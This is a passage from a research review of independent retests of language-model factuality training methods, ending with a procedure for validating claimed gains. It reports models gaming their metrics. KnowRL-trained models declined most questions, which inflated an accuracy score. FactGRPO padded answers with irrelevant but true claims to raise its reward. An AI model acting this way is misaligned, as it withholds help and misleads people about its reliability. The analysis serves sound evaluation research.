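| FactAlign: $F_1@100$, released Llama model | +7.3 points | +2.7 points |
| FactAlign: $F_1@100$, Gemma-2B retrained | +24.8 points | −2.6 points |
| KnowRL: accuracy on attempted questions, released model | 1.9% → 4.6% | 2.0% → 5.7% |
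| FactGRPO: biography precision | +21.2 points | +1.1 points |
| FAITH without retrieval: accuracy on questions it should know | +1.2 points | +0.3 points |

When Amatya and colleagues retested FLAME, its advantage on biographies was about half the published size, and the claim that it doesn't reduce helpfulness did not hold up. The original reward models and judge were unavailable, so they used replacements, and they can't tell how much of the shortfall comes from that change.

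FactAlign's largest published gain came mainly from longer answers. For Gemma-2B, a small open model, $F_1@100$ rose from 61.7 to 86.5, but precision rose only from 77.4% to 79.6%. Claims per answer doubled, from 66.8 to 135.1. With precision unchanged, an increase from about 52 supported claims to 100 would raise $F_1@100$ from 62 to 87. Unsupported claims also rose, from roughly 15 to 28 per answer. Huang and Chen themselves say that the method mostly increases the volume of output.

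The released Llama version did better in the retest. Supported claims rose from 30.5 to 32.4 per answer, and unsupported claims fell from 14.7 to 12.0. The gain is small, but it can't be the result of shorter answers.

The failed Gemma-2B run left out the general preference data, which made a large difference in Huang and Chen's own single-round experiments. Training on both general and factuality data gave an $F_1@100$ of 77.1, general data alone gave 68.9, and factuality data alone gave 61.3, slightly below the starting score. Without the general data, the model often repeated itself.

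An independent test reproduced KnowRL's score, but that score excludes questions the model declines to answer. On 500 SimpleQA questions, the original model declined 51 and got 9 of the other 449 right (2.0%). The released KnowRL model declined 465 and got 2 of the other 35 right (5.7%). The score nearly tripled even though correct answers fell from 9 to 2. The released model's refusal rate was more than twice the rate in Ren and colleagues' own test, so the model or the test settings may differ from theirs.

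The results of new KnowRL training runs depended heavily on the settings. Four runs either used the released code's learning rate, which is ten times the paper's, or skipped the cold-start stage. All four declined about 97% of questions or more. A fifth run, with the cold start and the paper's learning rate, declined 0.2%. Neither result suggests that the model learned which questions to decline.

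The FactGRPO run lasted 400 steps instead of about 3,700, so it tested about a tenth of the method's training, as Amatya and colleagues say. It trained a LoRA adapter, a small set of added parameters, whereas the original run updated the whole model. The reward barely rose during training.

For FAITH, they couldn't rebuild the retrieval stage, so the full system's published gain of about 10 points remains untested. The rebuilt model almost never declined a question, although FAITH is supposed to teach models to decline what they don't know. Dong and colleagues' formula suggests why:

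$$r = \mathbb{1}[\text{correct}] + u(s)$$

Here $s$ is the question's knowledge state and $u(s)$ is +2, +1, −1 or −2. Since $s$ is fixed for each question, $u(s)$ is the same for every answer to it. A refusal therefore gets the same reward as a wrong guess, and a guess might be right. The supervised examples don't teach refusal either, because their target is always the correct answer.

### One model and four common tests

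Amatya and colleagues then used each of the five methods to train Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with LoRA adapters. They tested the resulting models on 495 requests for biographies, 253 other factual requests (Alpaca-Fact), 1,000 SimpleQA questions and the 817 questions of TruthfulQA. They scored the long answers with VeriScore and graded the short ones with GPT-4o. In the third column below, a claim counts only if it is also relevant to the request.

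| Training | Biographies: supported claims | Biographies: precision (%) | Precision with relevance (%) | SimpleQA: right / declined (%) | TruthfulQA: right (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.0 | 35.1 | 28.3 | 3.4 / 81.2 | 41.6 |
| FLAME | 10.6 | 33.8 | 29.4 | 3.2 / 85.1 | 42.4 |
| FactAlign | 11.7 | 34.3 | 28.4 | 3.2 / 81.3 | 43.5 |
| KnowRL | 11.3 | 28.1 | 23.7 | 3.2 / 82.2 | 40.3 |
| FactGRPO | 10.1 | 34.2 | 30.1 | 5.2 / 41.4 | 23.1 |
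| FAITH | 0.4 | 37.4 | 37.2 | 4.9 / 0.0 | 17.0 |

Only two improvements over the untrained model were statistically significant. One was FAITH's precision on biographies when the score accounts for relevance. FAITH's training had shortened the biographies from an average of 274 words to 3, because its supervised examples are short answers to quiz-like questions. An answer with a single claim scores either 0% or 100%, so FAITH's average of 37% mostly shows that the model stated one correct fact for about 37% of the people. Its $F_1@20$ was about 0.04, compared with 0.37 for the untrained model.

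The other is FactGRPO's $F_1@20$ on biographies, which rose from 0.325 to 0.342, again with relevance. This gain is no longer significant if $K$ is 23 instead of 20.

The share of wrong answers, found by subtraction, changed much more. On SimpleQA, the untrained model answered 15.4% of questions wrongly, FactGRPO 53.4% and FAITH 95.1%. Yet FactGRPO had the best combined score on that test, 0.066 against 0.057 for the untrained model. The score is the harmonic mean of accuracy over all questions and accuracy over attempted ones, and when both are low, it changes little even if errors rise sharply. The untrained model is safer than FactGRPO for someone relying on the answers.

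FLAME improved slightly on this test, giving 37 fewer wrong answers and 2 fewer right answers per thousand questions. Refusing the same number of questions at random would have removed about 7 right answers, so this is weak evidence that FLAME's refusals were better than random.

Most of the drop in TruthfulQA scores came from the supervised stages. FactGRPO scored 23.6% and FAITH 16.5% before any reinforcement learning. FactGRPO's supervised stage trains the model to write a long chain of thought followed by a long answer, and on short questions the model wrote at length but mostly didn't use the required format. In every method with a separate supervised stage, the next stage changed precision and $F_1@K$ on long answers by less than three points. Amatya and colleagues conclude that the choice between reinforcement learning and fixed preference data matters little, but their short runs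 with small adapters are a weak test of that.

### Where the common test was unfair

FLAME had the least suitable test. Lin and colleagues claimed that it improved on standard alignment, not on the pretrained model. In their published results, the pretrained 70-billion-parameter model scored 53.1 on biographies when given five examples, while the FLAME version scored 47.9. The independent test applied FLAME to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which had already been through standard alignment, so FLAME came too late to prevent the harm it targets.

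The common test also did not follow FLAME's main rule, which is to train a model on its own answers to factual requests. Llama-2-70B had written the supervised examples for those requests instead. In Lin and colleagues' pilot study, a 7-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on its own biographies scored 37.9, while one fine-tuned on more accurate biographies, written with retrieved documents, scored 35.7. The gap was far wider after DPO, where training the model to prefer the best of its own answers gave 41.6 and training it to prefer the answers written with documents gave 23.5.

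It is debatable whether long answers are a fair test of FAITH. Amatya and colleagues argue that they are, because Dong and colleagues present FAITH as a general method for factuality. But Dong and colleagues define the task as giving a short answer to a factual question, and all four of their test sets use such questions. The three-word biographies show that FAITH is unsafe to use outside that task. Its performance on short-answer questions, where the trained model guessed at everything, is fairer evidence against it.

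The FactGRPO result doesn't show that the method fails at full scale, and independent evidence supports the method's main effect. Chen, Asai and colleagues compared their own method with a VeriScore reward, which they had no reason to favor. The VeriScore reward cut unsupported claims by 21 points, close to the 23-point rise in precision in the original study.

The supervised stage of FactGRPO has held up less well. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues reported that it raised precision by 10.9 points. When Amatya and colleagues trained on the 3,000 examples that group had released, precision stayed within about 0.2 points of the untrained model's on both sets of long answers. The shortened reinforcement learning run can't explain the missing gain, because it came after the supervised stage, but the small adapter or the different test questions might. Chen, Asai and colleagues similarly reduced unsupported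 claims by only 1.0 point when they fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on answers with high VeriScores.

Amatya and colleagues tested each method with a single training run on one 8-billion-parameter model, so their study is weak evidence of how the methods rank. It is better evidence that the published gains don't appear automatically when others with modest resources apply the methods to a different model.

### Other retests

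Independent replications of this kind are still rare. Most other retests are baselines in papers that promote a competing method. Luo and colleagues, for example, found that the rewards they rebuilt were barely better than no training on one of two models. Ren and colleagues rebuilt two earlier methods to compare with KnowRL. One of these, TruthRL, rewards refusals above errors. It reduced a DeepSeek model's wrong answers on their SimpleQA sample from 78.0% to 61.0%, while refusals rose from 20.3% to 37.7% and correct answers went from five to four out of 300. The reduction in errors carried over to a new model, but, as with KnowRL, there were too few correct answers to tell whether the model was refusing the questions it would otherwise have got wrong.

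The other method was FactTune, Tian and colleagues' early use of DPO. It cut a Skywork model's wrong answers on SimpleQA from 76.3% to 43.3%, while refusals rose to 56.3%. The improvement did not carry over to the Chinese version of the test, where wrong answers rose from 67.0% to 68.0%.

A more basic problem is that an evaluation can show changes in a model that hasn't changed. In *Phantom Gains*, Xu, Yan and colleagues (2026) studied models that learn mathematics from their own solutions. They also ran the same evaluation on an untrained copy of Qwen3-8B, so any change in its results had to come from the measurement.

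Xu and colleagues gave the untrained model the same 200 problems twice, taking its most probable token at each step. Although it wasn't trained between runs, it appeared to have learned to solve 6 problems and forgotten how to solve 9. Part of the cause was that the server processes many requests together, which slightly alters the calculations. In a separate test, sending requests one at a time cut the number of changed verdicts from 16 to 4. When Xu and colleagues instead used 128 samples per problem to estimate how often the model solved it, only one problem appeared to change.

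Results also vary between training runs. With one method, the model lost between 0.55 and 1.53 problems for each one it gained, depending on the random seed, so a single run could have shown either a net gain or a net loss. In another comparison, a fixed limit on answer length made the most effective form of training look the most destructive, because the model's style had changed and the limit cut off its answers.

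Their audit covers mathematics, so these error rates don't apply directly to factual claims. But factuality checkers are noisy too. When Amatya and colleagues ran VeriScore twice on the same answers, it extracted the same list of claims both times for fewer than half of them.

### How much the measuring instrument matters

In the common test, biography precision without the relevance filter rose by at most 2.3 points. Changing only the evaluation shifted the scores by much more.

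| Change to the evaluation | Effect on the same answers |
|---|---|
| Credit only relevant claims | Precision falls 4–7 points on biographies and 11–15 on Alpaca-Fact |
| Check biographies against Wikipedia instead of web search | Precision falls about 20 points |
| Grade TruthfulQA with gpt-oss-120b instead of GPT-4o | Up to a third of the labels change |
| Raise $K$ from 5 to 29 on biographies | The untrained model's $F_1@K$ falls from 0.44 to 0.33 |
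| Leave out answers with no claims | FAITH's precision on Alpaca-Fact rises from 10% to 78% |

The first two rows exclude FAITH, whose answers were too short for these changes to matter much. A change that lowers every model's score equally doesn't affect a comparison, but some of these changes also alter the ranking. With Wikipedia as the evidence, FactGRPO and FLAME moved from slightly below the untrained model on biographies to above it, and FactGRPO's lead was statistically significant. The finding that no method helped therefore depends partly on where the checker looks for evidence. Web search is probably the better source, since the Wikipedia articles supported only two-fifths of the claims that web search supported, but neither source is complete.

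The relevance filter matters to the claim that FactGRPO hacks its own reward. A first run without the relevance term produced the same padding that FactGRPO's developers had seen. In that run, an answer about a little-known garden designer described garden designers in general and received 0.93 from the precision term.

However, there is only weak evidence that these short runs taught the model to pad its answers. About 36% of FactGRPO's biographies contained supported but irrelevant claims, compared with up to 46% for the other models that gave long answers. The relevance filter reduced FactGRPO's precision less than the untrained model's on biographies, but more on Alpaca-Fact.

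To check VeriScore's labels, two of the researchers independently labelled 300 claims without seeing its verdicts. They agreed with each other on only 78% of the claims that both had labelled. When they agreed, VeriScore matched their label 84% of the time. That figure excludes the claims they disagreed on, which are presumably harder.

The errors were lopsided. Where the annotators agreed, they confirmed 97% of the claims that VeriScore had accepted but only 65% of its rejections. If these rates held for all claims, a measured precision $p$ would correspond to an actual precision of

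$$0.97p + 0.35(1-p) = 0.35 + 0.62p$$

A measured 35% would then correspond to a real figure of about 57%, and a measured gain of 10 points to a real gain of about 6. This correction is rough because the sample deliberately included equal numbers of accepted and rejected claims, half of them judged relevant. It also assumes that VeriScore makes the same kinds of mistakes before and after training, but training against a checker can change them.

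The automatic relevance labels had a similar bias. The annotators confirmed 99% of the claims that the filter kept but only 55% of those it removed, so filtering lowered precision by at most the measured amount.

### A procedure for testing a claimed gain

The failures in these studies suggest a procedure that a developer could follow before claiming that a method makes a model more reliable:

1. **Fix the comparison in advance.** Choose the questions, $K$, the evidence source and the treatment of empty answers before seeing results. Besides the untrained model, train a control on the same data without the auxiliary score. This catches gains that come from ordinary fine-tuning, and gains that depend on a convenient setting, like FactGRPO's at $K = 20$.
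2. **Evaluate the untrained model at least twice.** The difference between the passes shows how large a change noise alone can produce. Also record how many answers reach the length limit, since a cut-off answer can look like lost ability.
3. **Train with at least three random seeds.** Report every run, including any that collapse. This catches a lucky run, and settings as fragile as KnowRL's.
4. **Count right, wrong and declined answers over all questions.** This catches a score that rises only through refusals, like KnowRL's, and a model that gains a few right answers by guessing at everything.
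5. **Count supported and unsupported claims in long answers.** Merge duplicates, and report how many answers contain no claims. Precision alone would favour FAITH's three-word biographies, and $F_1@100$ alone would hide the extra unsupported claims in FactAlign's longer answers.
6. **Check relevance and overall quality separately.** Score only the claims that address the request, and have a judge compare whole answers without knowing which model wrote them. This catches true but useless padding, as well as helpfulness lost in the way the FLAME retest found.
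7. **Repeat the scoring with a held-out checker from another model family, and with another evidence source.** The new checker catches a policy that has adapted to the training checker's mistakes. The new source catches a gain that exists only where the first one happens to have good coverage.
8. **Have people label claims from before and after training.** They should not know which model wrote a claim or how the checker judged it, and the sample should include claims that the checker rejected. This catches mistakes that all the automatic checkers share.

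The number of human labels depends on the size of the gain. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in precision from $p_1$ to $p_2$ at the usual 5% significance level, a developer needs about

$$n = \frac{7.84\,[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)]}{(p_2-p_1)^2}$$

independently sampled claims from each model. A rise from 35% to 55%, about the size of the gain published for FactGRPO, takes fewer than 100 claims per model. A rise from 35% to 40% takes nearly 1,500, and more if many of them come from the same answers.
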